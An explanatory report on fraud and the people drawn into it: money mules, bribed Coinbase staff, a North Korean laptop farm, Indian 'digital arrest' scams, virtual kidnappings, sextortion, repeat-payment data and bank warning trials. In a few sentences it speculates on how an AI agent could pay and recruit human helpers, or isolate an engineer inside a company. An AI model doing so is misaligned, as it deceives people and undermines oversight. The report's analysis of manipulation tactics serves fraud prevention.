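In Britain, banks and other firms report suspected fraud to a database run by Cifas, a fraud-prevention body. Cifas' *Nearly three in five (59%) fraud-risk cases linked to identity fraud* reports more than 13,000 muling cases for January to June 2026, 69% more than in the same months of 2025. People under 30 accounted for 57% of these cases.

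The rise is less dramatic than it looks. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Fraud Cases Hit Record High in 2026* attributes part of it to better detection and to a new filing category for muling, introduced in 2025. The comparison also starts from a low point, since Payments Industry Intelligence's *UK money mule surge highlights fraud as national security threat* reports that filings fell 17% in the first half of 2025, mostly because of fewer cases among under-30s.

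A 69% rise to 13,000 implies about 7,700 cases in the first half of 2025. Cifas recorded over 22,000 in the new category that year, which would leave about 14,300 for the second half. If the two totals cover the same kinds of case, there were slightly fewer filings in early 2026 than in the preceding six months.

Banks also don't report some of the mules they know about. For *Firms' use of the National Fraud Database (NFD)*, the Financial Conduct Authority, the British regulator, looked at cases in which firms had closed a mule's account without reporting the customer. It disagreed with nearly a third of those decisions. Some firms had a policy of not reporting customers in certain age groups, so the age figures partly reflect whom banks choose to report.

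Information about motives is thinner, and much of it comes from people other than mules. Recruiters often promise easy cash, and many mules don't realise what part they are playing, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Euro Police Arrest Over 100 Money Mules*, an account of the 2017 operation. Credit Connect's *65% of money mules are under 30* (2025) cites a Cifas finding that 22% of British adults thought muling was legal, although it can lead to 14 years in prison. Someone who rents out an account in that belief is wrong about the law but, unlike Ruth, may know that he is moving a stranger's money, so a recruiter doesn't need a cover story like the telescope.

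Mules have to act quickly. An analysis by RUSI, a British security think tank, cited by Payments Industry Intelligence, found that more than half of the money entering mule accounts leaves within an hour. A recruiter therefore wants people who will follow an instruction at once, without talking it over with anyone.

### Bribed support staff at Coinbase

On 15 May 2025, the American cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase revealed that criminals had bribed overseas customer support agents for confidential records. Weiss and Roberts (2025) put the number of affected customers in the tens of thousands. This was under 1% of the customers who transacted each month, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Coinbase Reveals Insider Bribery Scheme Led to Data Breach, Potential $400M Cost*.

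According to Bloomberg Tax's *Coinbase Sued Over Bribed Workers’ Disclosure of User Data* (2025), the criminals got customers' names, contact details, images of identity documents, account data, partial bank account numbers and the last four digits of their Social Security numbers, along with some company data. They did not get passwords or the private keys that control customers' cryptocurrency, so they could not take the money directly.

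The attackers wanted the data so they could pose as Coinbase in phone calls and messages. A caller who knows your address, the last digits of your Social Security number and your recent transactions sounds like someone from your exchange. Customers, like help-desk agents, had to judge a stranger by what he knew.

Reports differ on how the bribed staff helped. Security Boulevard reports in *Coinbase Says Breach May Cost $400 Million, Issues $20 Million Bounty* (2025) that agents copied customer data from their support tools. SecurityInfoWatch reports that employees of outside contractors supplied login details, which the attackers then used themselves. Either way, the attackers bought access that staff needed for their ordinary work.

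Arab News' *Coinbase warns of up to $400 million hit from cyberattack* (2025) says the hackers paid several contractors and employees. Coinbase's disclosure didn't give the size of the bribes, but the hackers could have afforded large ones. Paying twenty agents $10,000 each would have cost $200,000, or 1% of the $20 million they demanded from Coinbase on 11 May to keep quiet. Coinbase refused and offered the same amount as a reward for information leading to the hackers' arrest and conviction. It estimated that repairing the damage and reimbursing customers would cost $180 million to $400 million, and said the figure could change.

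The agents were complicit because they took money for records they had no right to share. But an agent could still tell himself that he had sold only names and addresses, since someone else would later deceive the customer on a call the agent would never hear.

### A laptop farm in Arizona

North Korean IT workers can't legally work for American companies because of sanctions, so thousands of them apply for remote jobs under the names of real Americans. A company that hires one mails a laptop to what it thinks is the worker's home. The company might notice if he logged in from China, so he needs someone in the United States to receive the laptop, keep it running and let him control it from abroad. A house full of these laptops is called a laptop farm.

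Christina Chapman ran a laptop farm. In AARP's podcast *North Korean ‘Laptop Farm’ Scams Target American Companies*, reporter Robert McMillan says she had been living in a trailer in Minnesota without running water and struggling to find work after a coding course. FBI agent Joe Hooper adds that she failed a coding interview and that the same employer then offered her a job as its North American representative. Prosecutors say the first approach came in March 2020, when a stranger on LinkedIn asked her to "be the U.S. face" of a company.

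Over three years, an Arizona woman hosted laptops for IT workers, sent 49 devices overseas and deposited the workers' pay cheques. She also helped them submit false documents to employers. The scheme used 68 stolen identities, deceived 309 American businesses and brought in more than $17 million, according to the IRS's *Arizona woman sentenced for $17M information technology worker fraud scheme* (2025).

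Her lawyers said she did not at first understand how serious or illegal the work was. When she did, they said, she carried on to help pay for her mother's cancer treatment (Michigan Public, 2025). She told the FBI she had no idea North Korea was involved, and Hooper thinks she believed the workers were in or from China.

*United States of America v. Christina Chapman*, the US Department of Justice's 2024 indictment, quotes many of her messages, which fit her account of the early months better than her account of the later ones. In June 2022 a worker asked to have his wages paid into her bank account. She replied that she could go to prison if the government flagged it, and said she was asking a bank manager how to do it properly. She seems to have still hoped the job was legal.

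By November 2022 it was much harder to think so. A worker told her that he was Asian, that the real owner of the name he was using was a black man with a criminal record, and that employers were asking about the offences. She gave him a cover story. The following March another worker admitted that the name on a pay cheque belonged to nobody and offered her 30% of about $3,800. She agreed to try to deposit the cheque. In August 2023 she wrote, "I can go to FEDERAL PRISON for falsifying federal documents."

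Hooper thinks she was turning a blind eye because she didn't want to lose a steady income. The messages suggest that by the end she knew the work was criminal, since she named the crime and kept doing it.

She charged the workers $176,850 in fees, according to *An American who helped North Korean IT workers rake in $17.1 million* (Gerut, 2025). That is about $4,900 a month, or 1% of what the scheme brought in, and she had two assistants to pay. She used the money to move from the trailer to a house near Phoenix, and she travelled to Japan to follow a favourite band.

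The FBI searched the house in October 2023 and seized more than 90 laptops. Chapman contacted her handler, who told her to delete their messages, and she tried to. She later posted a video from her car, on her way to a homeless shelter. In February 2025 she pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit wire fraud, aggravated identity theft and conspiracy to launder money. In July a judge sentenced her to 102 months in prison and ordered her to pay back the $176,850 and forfeit another $284,556 that was due to go to the North Koreans.

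### How a crime becomes a set of errands

In September 2023 a worker using the name "Ryan F." needed someone to collect his identity badge from an aerospace and defence company. Chapman said she would send an assistant, but warned him that her assistants did not know about the "borrowed identities". Three weeks later she received $200 for the errand from a manager's account.

An assistant who collects a badge is doing ordinary courier work. To see anything wrong with it, she would have to know that the man who asked for the badge was not Ryan F., that the real Ryan F. had never heard of the job, and that Chapman, a woman in Arizona, was keeping Ryan F.'s laptop switched on. Chapman knew all this, but said she didn't know where the wages ended up. She also didn't know how the workers were organised. In one argument over whose laptop to set up first, she complained that she couldn't tell who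 was on which team, and said she had got people in trouble before by revealing names.

The organisers divided up other parts of the work too. McMillan says one person may send out job applications, another take the interview and a third write the code. In August 2023 a worker who had to take a drug test planned to have someone else take it in New York. He asked Chapman to print a temporary driving licence in his assumed name and post it there, and she did.

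Dividing the work also let Chapman give up the task that frightened her most without leaving the job. In the message about federal prison, she asked the workers to find somebody else to fill in their employment forms, but said she would still post them. An organiser who splits one large favour into many small ones may only have to find another person for the task that is refused, rather than risk a refusal that ends the whole arrangement.

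But the organisers couldn't keep everyone ignorant, because somebody had to connect the parcels, names and cheques. In this scheme, Chapman did much of that work. They paid her regularly to keep her involved, since she would have seen through any cover story during three years of doing the paperwork herself.

### What an absent organiser can obtain

These cases leave little doubt that people can get physical and financial help from those they deal with online. Chapman provided her employers with an address, an internet connection, and the use of her bank account and debit cards, and she ran errands for them. In a separate case, the US Department of Justice announced sentences for two more Americans, Kejia Wang and Zhenxing Wang, who had run laptop farms for a scheme involving more than 100 companies. Kejia Wang received 108 months.

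An AI agent could send the same messages and do some of the same remote programming to earn money to pay a helper. But the North Koreans also relied on people Chapman never saw. Someone in Dandong, a Chinese city on the North Korean border, received the laptops she mailed, and people with Chinese identity documents held the accounts that took in the money. An agent acting alone would have to recruit people for those jobs too, and would need a way to pay the first of them.

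Fingerprint checks were harder for the organisers to get around, because an assistant can collect a worker's badge for him but can't provide his fingerprints. A worker using the name "Sion W." got a contracting job with US Immigration and Customs Enforcement, which required fingerprints. He never supplied any, and the agency did not clear him to work. Another worker, facing a fingerprint appointment for a job with the Federal Protective Service, reported a death in the family and quit.

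### Accomplices who were never caught

Chapman was easy to find. A company noticed that a remote employee's addresses didn't match and called the FBI, which saw a lot of equipment going to one house. She had also shown her shelves of laptops on TikTok. Hosts who keep only a couple of laptops and don't post videos of them are much less likely to appear in case files, so the convicted hosts may have worked on a larger scale, and less carefully, than most.

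It is also unclear how many helpers know what they are doing. After local news covered Chapman's case, other people who had set up laptops at home phoned the FBI to say they might be part of a fraud. Rubrik (2026), a security company's blog, quotes a researcher who has tracked the North Koreans' helpers in several countries and thinks about half are unaware. One unaware helper, a military veteran, had listed "laptop farm" on his résumé. The estimate covers only helpers the researcher found, and it may be too high because unwitting helpers have less reason to hide.

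The case files leave out the people who said no. The indictment does not give the number of other people who got the same LinkedIn message before Chapman answered it, and nobody outside the gang knows how many Coinbase agents turned down a bribe.

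## Case reports on digital arrest and sextortion

The organisers of the laptop-farm scheme kept Christina Chapman working by paying her, but other fraudsters use threats. In a digital arrest, people posing as police accuse someone of a crime, order them to stay on a video call and keep them there until they hand over their savings. In sextortion, a blackmailer threatens to show someone's intimate pictures to family and friends. Ruth looked forward to Daniel's messages, but victims of these two frauds want to get away, and they pay because they think it will free them.

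### From a parcel to a payment

Indian law does not provide for digital arrest. Barik explains in *'Digital arrest'* that no agency in India can arrest anyone by video call or demand money to drop a case.

The first caller usually claims to work for a courier, a bank or the telecoms regulator. He tells the target that a parcel in her name contains drugs, or that criminals have misused her Aadhaar (national identity) number. She seems to be a victim of identity theft, so she has good reason to stay on the line. The caller then transfers her to someone posing as a police officer. Because the call seems to pass from one organisation to another, the second speaker appears to confirm the first caller's story, much as the false lawyer backed up the false chief executive in the New York case.

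In a digital arrest scam, a caller posing as a police officer accuses the victim of money laundering or trafficking. He says she can stay out of jail if she remains on a video call, and he forbids her to tell anyone. He shows her forged warrants and court orders, sometimes with a fake police station behind him. Finally, he asks her to move her money to an account for "verification" and promises to return it.

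Jain (2025), in *The Digital Arrest Scam That Made India's Supreme Court Take Note*, quotes the journalist Srinivas Kodali, who has a simpler explanation for why people pay. He says Indians see the police as corrupt and will pay a bribe when an officer on a screen asks for one. That may be true of some victims, but the two described next expected a refund. They obeyed out of fear, but they would not have sent the officer everything they owned without also trusting him.

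### A week in Lucknow and six months in Bengaluru

In August 2024 a caller told Ruchika Tandon, a neurologist in Lucknow, that the telecoms regulator was about to cut off her phone because of 22 complaints about harassing messages. According to the BBC's *'You are under digital arrest'*, a false police officer then accused her of laundering money for traffickers while voices behind him shouted for her arrest. He seemed to soften and offered to persuade the Central Bureau of Investigation (CBI) to put her in "digital custody" instead of a cell. Her phone could not make video calls, so the fraudsters made her drive to a shop and buy one that could.

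For the next six days, three men and a woman watched her over Skype while she cooked and slept. She told her hospital she was ill. When an uncle visited, they made her hide under a bed with the camera running. They asked her more than 700 questions and staged a trial, making her wear white out of respect for the judge. When she cried, they told her to breathe deeply and relax, saying she had only laundered money, not killed anyone. After she transferred nearly 25 million rupees (about $300,000) from her own and her family's savings, the callers hung up. Back at work, she searched online for "digital custody" and found newspaper stories about other victims.

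A 57-year-old software engineer in Bengaluru stayed under the fraudsters' control for much longer. Rediff's *187 bank transfers in 6 months* (2025) describes her complaint to the police. On 15 September 2024, a caller posing as a courier told her that a parcel in her name held passports, credit cards and drugs. Fake CBI officers then took over the call, said criminals were watching her house and warned her not to contact the police. Her son was about to get married, and she kept quiet because she feared for her family.

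One man watched her over Skype for two days and another for a week. A third, who called himself Pradeep Singh, then spoke to her every day. She declared all her assets to him and began sending money on 24 September. In late October he asked for a surety of 20 million rupees, and later for taxes. On 1 December, five days before her son's engagement, she received a forged letter clearing her name. She then fell ill for a month, but the fraudsters kept demanding processing charges and postponing the refund until 26 March 2025, when they stopped replying. She had made 187 transfers totalling about 318 million rupees, or $3.8 million at the same exchange rate. She went to the police only after the wedding in June.

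The clearance letter worked like a convincer, although it gave her relief rather than money. She had done as she was told and the arrest had apparently ended, so she had some reason to believe the refund would come too.

### Students who staged their own kidnappings

Fraudsters use the same opening on Chinese students abroad, but then demand money from the parents. Police call this virtual kidnapping because nobody seizes the student.

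Volný's *Rodiče dostali od syna krátké video, že je v bezpečí* retells Thai police statements about a student who left Shanghai for Sydney on 3 September 2026. A week later, someone posing as an Australian immigration officer phoned him and transferred him to someone posing as a Chinese policeman. The callers made him keep his camera on day and night, report every move and avoid his family. He bought cryptocurrency worth 30,000 yuan as bail. After nine weeks, they told him he was in danger in Australia and had to hide in Thailand, and paid for his flight and hotel.

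On 14 November the student's parents received a six-second video in which he said he was safe. The Thaiger's *Police free Chinese student in Pattaya after 10-million-baht ransom threat* reports that two hours later a message from his account demanded 2 million yuan, and another message threatened to cut off his arm. The parents called the Chinese police, who asked Thailand for help. Thai officers found him unharmed in a hotel within 30 minutes.

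A 21-year-old student in Hong Kong took a more active part. Scammers posing as police made her sign a secrecy agreement and tell her father she needed HK$1.4 million for a master's degree, according to MGR Online's *จัดฉากลักพาตัวในไทย! แก๊งคอลฯ ปลอม ตร.จีน หลอก นศ.ในฮ่องกง*. They then sent her to Bangkok to "help with the investigation". Pattaya Mail's *Thai Police rescue Chinese student trapped in elaborate 'Virtual Kidnapping' scam* reports that she bought rope, a knife, body paint and red lipstick and used them to fake her injuries. Security cameras showed nobody else entering her room. She realised it was a fraud only when her father came to Thailand to look for her.

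Isolation helps the fraudsters in these cases because the student has nobody to consult and the parents, unable to reach their child, find the ransom message believable. VOA's *Cyber 'Kidnapping' Scams Target Chinese Students Around the World* cites a man who had helped four such students. He said the callers first asked whether the student had recently received money from home. If so, they called the transfer illegal or said criminals were after the family, which gave the student a reason to cut off contact. He also thought many Chinese people are afraid of their own police and that parents hesitate to call the American police.

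The method is older than today's chatbots. Victoria Police's *Police warn of increased targeting re scams affecting Chinese speaking community* (2025) dates the first reports of scammers posing as officials in Victoria, Australia, to July 2017. In 2020, according to the South China Morning Post, families in New South Wales reported at least eight fake kidnappings, and fraudsters made about A$3.2 million.

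### Why isolation and constant contact work

Most people accused of money laundering would phone a relative or a lawyer, who could quickly end the fraud. The scammers' order to keep the matter secret prevents that call. Nirali Bhatia, a psychologist whom Jain interviewed, says that isolation increases the victim's fear and leaves them with no one to check the story with.

The camera lets the fraudsters see when their control is weakening. Daniel knew of Ruth's doubts only if she wrote about them, whereas Tandon's watchers could see her break down and knew at once when her uncle arrived. Being on camera also keeps the victim busy and tired. Rasik Modi, a 75-year-old man in Gujarat, had to leave the call on overnight and attend "meetings" at random hours. Tandon did not notice that the false judge's insignia had a picture of the recently retired Chief Justice.

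The secrecy order also makes the victim see possible rescuers as threats. Someone who believes that criminals are watching her house, or that talking to other officials will lead to her arrest, has a reason to avoid the real police. Each lie she tells a relative or employer makes it harder for them to notice that anything is wrong.

Suspicion at the start does not always protect people. Shweta Arya, who worked in Gurgaon, correctly thought the first call was a scam but stayed on the line to see where it would lead. She spent eight days under digital arrest and lost her life savings. She later told Jain that she had felt hypnotised. Other victims' relatives use the same word, but it doesn't explain the experience. Researchers can't use case reports to separate the effects of isolation, lack of sleep and fear of the police, because most victims experienced all three. They can at least isolate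 fear of the police with controlled tests of authority.

Having one person watch Tandon day and night for six days would take 144 hours of labour, compared with the 60 hours that Daniel spent on Ruth over two months. Software that could watch a camera and give orders would remove much of that labour, but it would not help an AI agent inside a company cut an engineer off from the colleagues he sees every day.

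### What ended the calls

Some calls ended because the victim had nothing left. In September 2025, fraudsters posing as officials held Shashi and Harish Sachdeva, a retired couple in Haryana. The couple think the fraudsters themselves messaged their daughter once they had taken everything. Most of the other cases ended after someone outside the call noticed something odd.

Modi went to a bank in July to borrow 3 million rupees against his gold. The Indian Express' *Gujarat HardLook* reports that the officer he met thought this was a lot to need at once and told a colleague, who asked Modi why he wanted it. Modi hesitated, then said the police were on his phone. The colleague looked at the screen, saw a man with a blurred face and called the real police.

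Victims often resist this kind of help. In September 2026 an 80-year-old man in Agra asked his bank to transfer 8.1 million rupees and said he was buying property for his son. According to Amar Ujala's *यूपी: साइबर अपराधियों ने इस कदर डराया* (2026), he avoided giving the son's number and insisted he could send his own money to anyone he liked. The staff held the payment until they reached his daughter-in-law, a lawyer. She came to the bank and explained that he was under digital arrest.

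In Ahmedabad, a financial consultant grew suspicious when an elderly client asked him late one evening to sell 9.3 million rupees of mutual funds. He visited the next day, found a forged summons on the client's phone and brought the police. The client drove them out of the house because his callers had told him he would go to jail if he involved other officials. The police needed nearly 12 hours to convince him and his wife that the callers were frauds. The couple could not rely on uniforms to identify real police, since the false officers had uniforms too. In another case in Gujarat, a woman believed her callers had kidnapped her relatives in the United States until other family members reached those relatives by video call.

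Some rescues depended partly on luck. Delhi police were tracing money stolen from someone else when they reached the home of an elderly woman who was still under digital arrest. NDTV's *Money Trail From Rs 67 Lakh Fraud Leads Police To 'Digital Arrest' Victim* reports that she had already transferred 6 million rupees but still had her shares and mutual funds. Nilanjan Mukhopadhyay, a journalist in Delhi, played a larger part in his own escape. After 28 hours, a caller asked why he had not cashed in his investments, which struck him as a strange question for a policeman. He slipped out of his study to tell his wife, and friends told her to unplug the modem.

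A police visit may not end the scam, because a victim who still believes the story can go back to the scammers. The Tab's *Warning* (2026) describes a 19-year-old Chinese student in Edinburgh who sent his family videos of himself covered in fake blood after police had found him unharmed in a hotel.

### Official counts and the Supreme Court

The Sachdevas wrote to India's Supreme Court, which opened a case in October 2025. Mishra (2026), in *SC flags bank officials' role in digital arrest scams, orders coordination*, reports that the court ordered a nationwide CBI investigation in December. The government has since given the court regular figures, which Barik summarises. The monthly and average figures in the table were calculated by dividing the others.

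| Period | Complaints | Per month | Reported losses (million rupees) | Average loss per complaint (rupees) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 123,672 | 10,306 | 19,350 | 156,000 |
| 2025 | 58,239 | 4,853 | 12,110 | 208,000 |
| January–August 2026 | 21,928 | 2,741 | 6,470 | 295,000 |

Complaints have fallen steeply, but the fall seems to have stopped during 2026. Hindustan Times' *Supreme Court tightens rules to curb 'digital arrests'* describes an earlier report to the court that recorded 16,377 complaints by the end of June, or about 2,730 a month. The later total implies about 2,780 a month for July and August.

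Meanwhile, the average loss has nearly doubled. Publicity may have warned off people who would have lost small sums, or people with small losses may have stopped reporting them. A few very large cases also raise the average. One elderly woman in Bengaluru paid 240 million rupees between January and May 2026 before her bank manager called the police, according to a Kannada-language report by the news site ETV Bharat (2026). Her loss alone would account for nearly 4% of the losses in the table's last row.

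*'Smash The Phone, And The Arrest Ends'* (Saxena, 2026) reports that at a hearing on 29 October 2026, Chief Justice Surya Kant asked what was wrong with the victims and said, "Hit the mobile on the wall and the arrest goes." Breaking the phone would end the call, but the victims believed that the police knew where they lived. Hindustan Times' *Banks must compensate digital arrest victims if due diligence fails* reports that N. S. Nappinai, a lawyer advising the court, replied that fear of arrest often makes people comply.

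The judges have put most of their pressure on the banks. Onmanorama's *Digital arrest scam* (2026) reports that in February the Chief Justice asked why a bank's software raised no alarm when a pensioner who usually took out 15,000 or 20,000 rupees moved 5 million. A bank faces the same difficulty as a help desk, because a customer who is really buying a house also empties his savings. A police officer in Ahmedabad asks banks to report such payments anyway and leave the checking to the police. One customer there lost 70 million rupees through two banks without the police hearing about the payments. The central bank has drafted rules for temporary holds on suspicious payments, which would delay a genuine buyer but give a victim's relatives a chance to find out what is going on.

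Nappinai has also suggested that apps such as WhatsApp cut off video calls or show a warning after six to twelve hours. Fraudsters could call again after a cut-off. A warning might work better, because it would reach the victim during the call, when she otherwise hears only from the fraudsters.

### Sextortion

Sextortion starts with flirtation. The blackmailer poses as someone attractive, often about the victim's age, and asks for an intimate picture. Once he has it, he drops the affection, names some of the victim's relatives and friends he has found on social media, and threatens to send them the picture.

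All this can happen in a single evening. Daniel needed two months because Ruth had to trust him with her savings and go on trusting him while she sent more. A blackmailer needs the victim's trust only until the picture arrives. A digital arrest ends when the victim learns that the officer is an impostor, but blackmail can continue after the victim learns that the girl he was writing to is a man in a rented house, because the blackmailer still has the picture.

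A blackmailer can still threaten a victim who has paid, because he keeps a copy of the picture and now knows that the victim will pay. If one in 100 strangers pays him £200, approaching a stranger is worth £2 to him on average. If half of those who have paid once would pay £200 again, going back to one of them is worth £100. The blackmailers in Tachileik lived on commission, so they had a strong incentive to return to people who had already paid. Publishing the picture earns a blackmailer nothing and means he can no longer threaten to publish it, though he may still do it out of spite.

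A blackmailer can use an image generator to turn an ordinary social media photograph into a fake intimate picture. He can then target people who never sent one, without flirting with them first. Because he doesn't build trust, this is extortion rather than confidence fraud. The victim can truthfully say that the picture is fake but may not expect to be believed.

Many sextortion victims are minors, and blackmailers who want money often choose teenage boys. A teenager usually has little money to pay with, and he may keep quiet without being told to because he fears his parents' reaction more than anything the blackmailer could do. Some victims have killed themselves. Their families may not learn of the blackmail unless someone examines the phone, so any count of these deaths is probably too low.

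### People who hung up or refused to pay

We can't answer the Chief Justice's question about the victims well without knowing how many people get these calls. Most people probably hang up, and someone who hangs up after a minute has little reason to file a complaint. If the callers had reached ten million people in the first eight months of 2026, the 21,928 complaints would represent about 0.2% of them, or about 2% if they had reached one million. The complaints also leave out victims who were too frightened or ashamed to report. The software engineer in Bengaluru waited more than two months after her callers fell silent before reporting, and Arya needed 20 days to get the police to register her case.

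Virtual kidnappings are easier to detect than scams in which a student pays "bail" and hears no more, because the family gets a ransom demand, while the student who paid bail may tell nobody. Hong Kong police recorded more than 40 mainland students among the victims of people posing as Chinese officials in the first quarter of 2026, and only one of them had gone to Thailand to stage a kidnapping, according to MGR Online. Police in New South Wales think some victims are missing from their figures, The Nightly reports in *Virtual kidnapping scams on the rise prompting fresh warning to international students*.

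Unreported cases also bias the evidence on what happens when sextortion victims pay or refuse. Victims rarely report the crime if blocking the blackmailer or paying once ends the contact. Most of those who do report it had a blackmailer who came back, so reported cases will make both refusing and paying look worse than they usually turn out.

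## Why victims keep paying: follow-up studies and failed warnings

Unlike a blackmailer, Daniel has nothing to hold over Ruth, who could stop paying at any time. Yet the average romance scam in UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) involved nearly ten payments. Some of a victim's reasons to keep paying get stronger as the losses grow, which helps explain why so many victims ignore warnings from banks, police and relatives.

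### Ruth's payments one by one

Suppose Ruth sent her £40,000 in three transfers after the £300 test, and the site then asked her for two fees.

| Payment | Amount | Reason Ruth hears | Balance on the screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £300 | A trial of the site | £340, which she withdraws |
| 2 | £5,000 | Small stakes earn little | £6,000 |
| 3 | £12,000 | An opportunity closes on Friday | £22,000 |
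| 4 | £23,000 | Larger accounts earn more | £58,000 |
| 5 | £5,800 | Tax of 10% before any withdrawal | £58,000 |
| 6 | £2,900 | A security check on a frozen account | £58,000 |

For the first four payments, Daniel needs only the trust he has already built. By the fifth, Ruth has tried to withdraw her money and failed, so she has reason to doubt him. But she sees £58,000 on the screen and thinks £5,800 might release it. As a bet, the fee is worth paying if

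*q* × *B* > *F*,

where *q* is the chance that the site will pay out, *B* the balance and *F* the fee. For the tax, *q* has to be above 10%, and for the security check only 5%. Ruth could think the site is very probably a fraud and still pay in the hope of recovering her money. Daniel can keep a more suspicious victim by asking for less.

The £40,000 Ruth has already sent is not in the formula, and her mistake is in her estimate of *q*. A friend looking at the same screen would put *q* close to zero, since a genuine broker could deduct the fee from the balance. Ruth puts it higher, partly because a low estimate would mean she had already lost £40,000, and each payment increases the loss she would have to admit. This is escalation of commitment, which means putting more into a failing course because of what one has already put in.

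If she stopped paying, she would lose Daniel as well as the money. He has written to her every day for months, and if the site is a fraud, so is he. She would also have to tell her sister about the payments. Daniel already knows about them and doesn't think her foolish, so he is the easiest person to ask for advice.

The male victims of Operation Date Bait, the Indonesian dating fraud, heard a similar series of reasons to pay. OpenAI lists a "VIP card", support for a "chosen girl" in a competition and a hotel deposit, followed by "compensation settlements" and "verification deposits". In one letter, the scammers told a victim to pay 20.5 million rupiah to correct an invented data error and promised him a bonus of 39.86 million. OpenAI converts the demand to $12,000, but at 2026 exchange rates it was closer to $1,200.

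Researchers have little direct evidence on which motive matters most. Langton, Preble and colleagues (2023), in *Mass Marketing Elder Fraud Intervention*, surveyed Americans who had paid mail fraudsters. In the two groups that had received official warning letters, 75% and 64% of those who answered the question had told nobody about the fraud. Their silence is consistent with shame, but embarrassment made up only about a tenth of the reported reactions to the letter. Worry about future fraud and anger at the scammers were each about twice as common. Only a quarter of the people in the study returned the survey, and the most ashamed may have been the least likely to return it.

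### How often the same people pay again

UK Finance, the trade body for British banks, counted 61,501 payments across 6,335 romance-scam cases in 2025. The average of 9.7 payments per case was the highest among eight types of scam. Investment scams averaged 3.8, and purchase scams, in which goods never arrive, averaged 1.5. Payments per romance case have risen from 5.7 in 2020, while the average payment has fallen from about £1,350 to £640.

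These averages count each account as one case, so a victim who paid from two banks counts twice, and a few people with dozens of payments can raise the average. UK Finance thinks fraudsters usually start with small requests, but the averages don't show the order of payments, and a large payment followed by eight small fees would produce the same total. According to FF News, the bank TSB found a similar average among its own customers, with 11 payments and £7,500 lost before discovery.

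Bank figures also miss frauds that nobody reports. In the Central Bank of Ireland's *New Central Bank research reveals one in three Irish adults have experienced* (2026), 38% of fraud victims had never reported the fraud. A survey can count some of these people, but only if they remember the fraud and will admit to it. It will miss a woman who still believes in her psychic, because she doesn't think she was defrauded.

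Fraudsters, however, record a victim's payment whether or not she ever understands what happened. *Fraud victimization across the lifespan* (2024) uses such records to avoid under-reporting, combining four databases of people who paid mail fraudsters. American postal inspectors had seized the databases from two businesses that sold fake psychic readings and two that promised fake prizes. All four tracked their victims with the kind of software that ordinary companies use for customers.

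Langton and colleagues found 1,383,755 victims in these records and nearly 11.9 million payments between 1999 and 2018. About 62% of the victims paid more than once. The 9% who paid more than 20 times made an average of 59 payments, totaling $1,771 per victim, and supplied 62% of the revenue. The 38% who paid once supplied 3%.

The amounts hardly changed over repeated payments, although escalation of commitment might lead us to expect them to keep growing. Victims of prize scams sent about $24 the first time and $25 after the twentieth payment. Victims of psychic scams sent $20 the first time and $32 the second, but their later payments rose only to about $37.

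The average gap between payments shrank from 201 days between the first two to 20 days after the twentieth. Victims may have become easier to persuade, but there are more ordinary explanations. Only frequent payers reach a twenty-first payment, so the later averages exclude everyone else. Fraudsters also trade lists of people who have paid, and those people then get more letters. The National Institute of Justice's *Insights Into Mail Fraud Come From Scammers' Own Records* (2025) explains that the databases contain no record of unanswered letters, so researchers can't use them to tell which explanation is right.

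The records show that fraudsters can get people to pay dozens of times without months of personal conversation. These businesses did it with mass mailings, though for much smaller sums than Daniel wanted.

### Recovery scams

In a recovery scam, a fraudster offers, for a fee, to recover money the victim lost to an earlier fraud. He may have run that fraud himself or bought her details from whoever did. Either way, he knows she is willing to pay and wants her money back.

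The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) received more than 10,500 complaints about recovery scams in 2025, with estimated losses of $1.4 billion, according to ASIS International's *Half of 2025 U.S. Fraud Losses Were Linked to Cryptocurrency Scams*. That is about $133,000 per complaint, more than six times the average for all internet crime complaints that year. The average may be high partly because recovery scammers have good reason to target people who lost a lot, and partly because some complainants included the money they lost in the first fraud.

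In February 2026, OpenAI described a recovery scam that it called Operation False Witness and said very probably originated in Cambodia. The scammers used ChatGPT to write advertisements and messages for at least six fake law firms, several of which sometimes shared the same "attorney". They used the model most often for translation, but also asked for replies in American English or in the style of a lawyer. They also used it to make false bar association cards and attorney registration records. One of their websites imitated the IC3, where a victim might have gone to report the first fraud.

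The scammers promised to charge nothing until they had recovered all the money. They then told victims that the money was ready but that they had to pay a 15% "service fee" to receive it. At that rate, Ruth would have to pay £6,000 to get back her £40,000. This is the same tactic as the site's tax demand, with a lawyer in place of the broker. The scammers also drew up confidentiality agreements to keep victims from seeking outside help. OpenAI inferred from their messages that some individuals had lost thousands of dollars, but could not verify this.

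### Victims who reject help

A bank that questions a payment depends on the customer to answer truthfully. Callsign, which sells security products, reports that scammers coach victims to get past warnings. The man in Agra gave his bank a plausible answer when he said he was buying property for his son.

Coaching can supply an answer, and it can also discredit a warning before the victim hears it. If Daniel tells Ruth in advance that banks hate to lose deposits and will try to put her off, the bank's warning confirms his prediction and may make her trust him more. He can discredit her sister in the same way, by telling Ruth that families often resent a new friendship. When the sister objects, Ruth may stop confiding in her and confide only in Daniel.

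Other customers never consider the warning. Finextra's *Banks' scam warnings failing to stop their customers taking risks* reports a commercial survey in which only a third of British adults said they read their bank's fraud warnings before paying.

### Trials of warnings

*Preventing Payments Fraud in the FinTech Era* (Akesson, Gathergood and Quispe-Torreblanca, 2023) tested warnings with a simulated banking app. The 8,958 British adults who finished the experiment each considered three payments: an invoice for a new kitchen, a laptop on Facebook Marketplace and an overdue tax bill. One of the three was fraudulent and contained clues to the fraud. Participants earned more if they made the genuine payments and refused the fraudulent one.

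With an ordinary app, 22% of participants paid the fraudster. Messages about the money they could lose, or about what other people do, cut that by 18%, to roughly one in six. These messages had no effect on payments of the false tax bill, and they stopped working when the fraud came third, perhaps because people had got used to them. Prominent buttons for cancelling or postponing a payment worked much better. When the researchers combined the buttons with warnings aimed mainly at suspicious payments, only 4% paid the fraudster.

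The buttons also put people off genuine payments. In the combined design, the share of genuine requests that people paid fell from 57% to 50%. This matters because most payments are genuine. If 100 out of 100,000 payment requests were fraudulent and customers behaved as participants did in the experiment, the combined design would stop 18 frauds and nearly 7,000 genuine payments. Akesson and colleagues think they overestimated the effect on genuine payments, because they had told participants that some requests might be false. The Payment Systems Regulator's *Using behavioural economics to understand and prevent APP fraud* uses the same trade-off to argue for aiming warnings at risky payments in Britain.

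Participants in this experiment had no months-long friendship with the person asking for money, and nobody was coaching them on the phone. A cancel button helps someone who already has doubts and wants a way out, but it would probably do less for Ruth, who wants the payment to go through.

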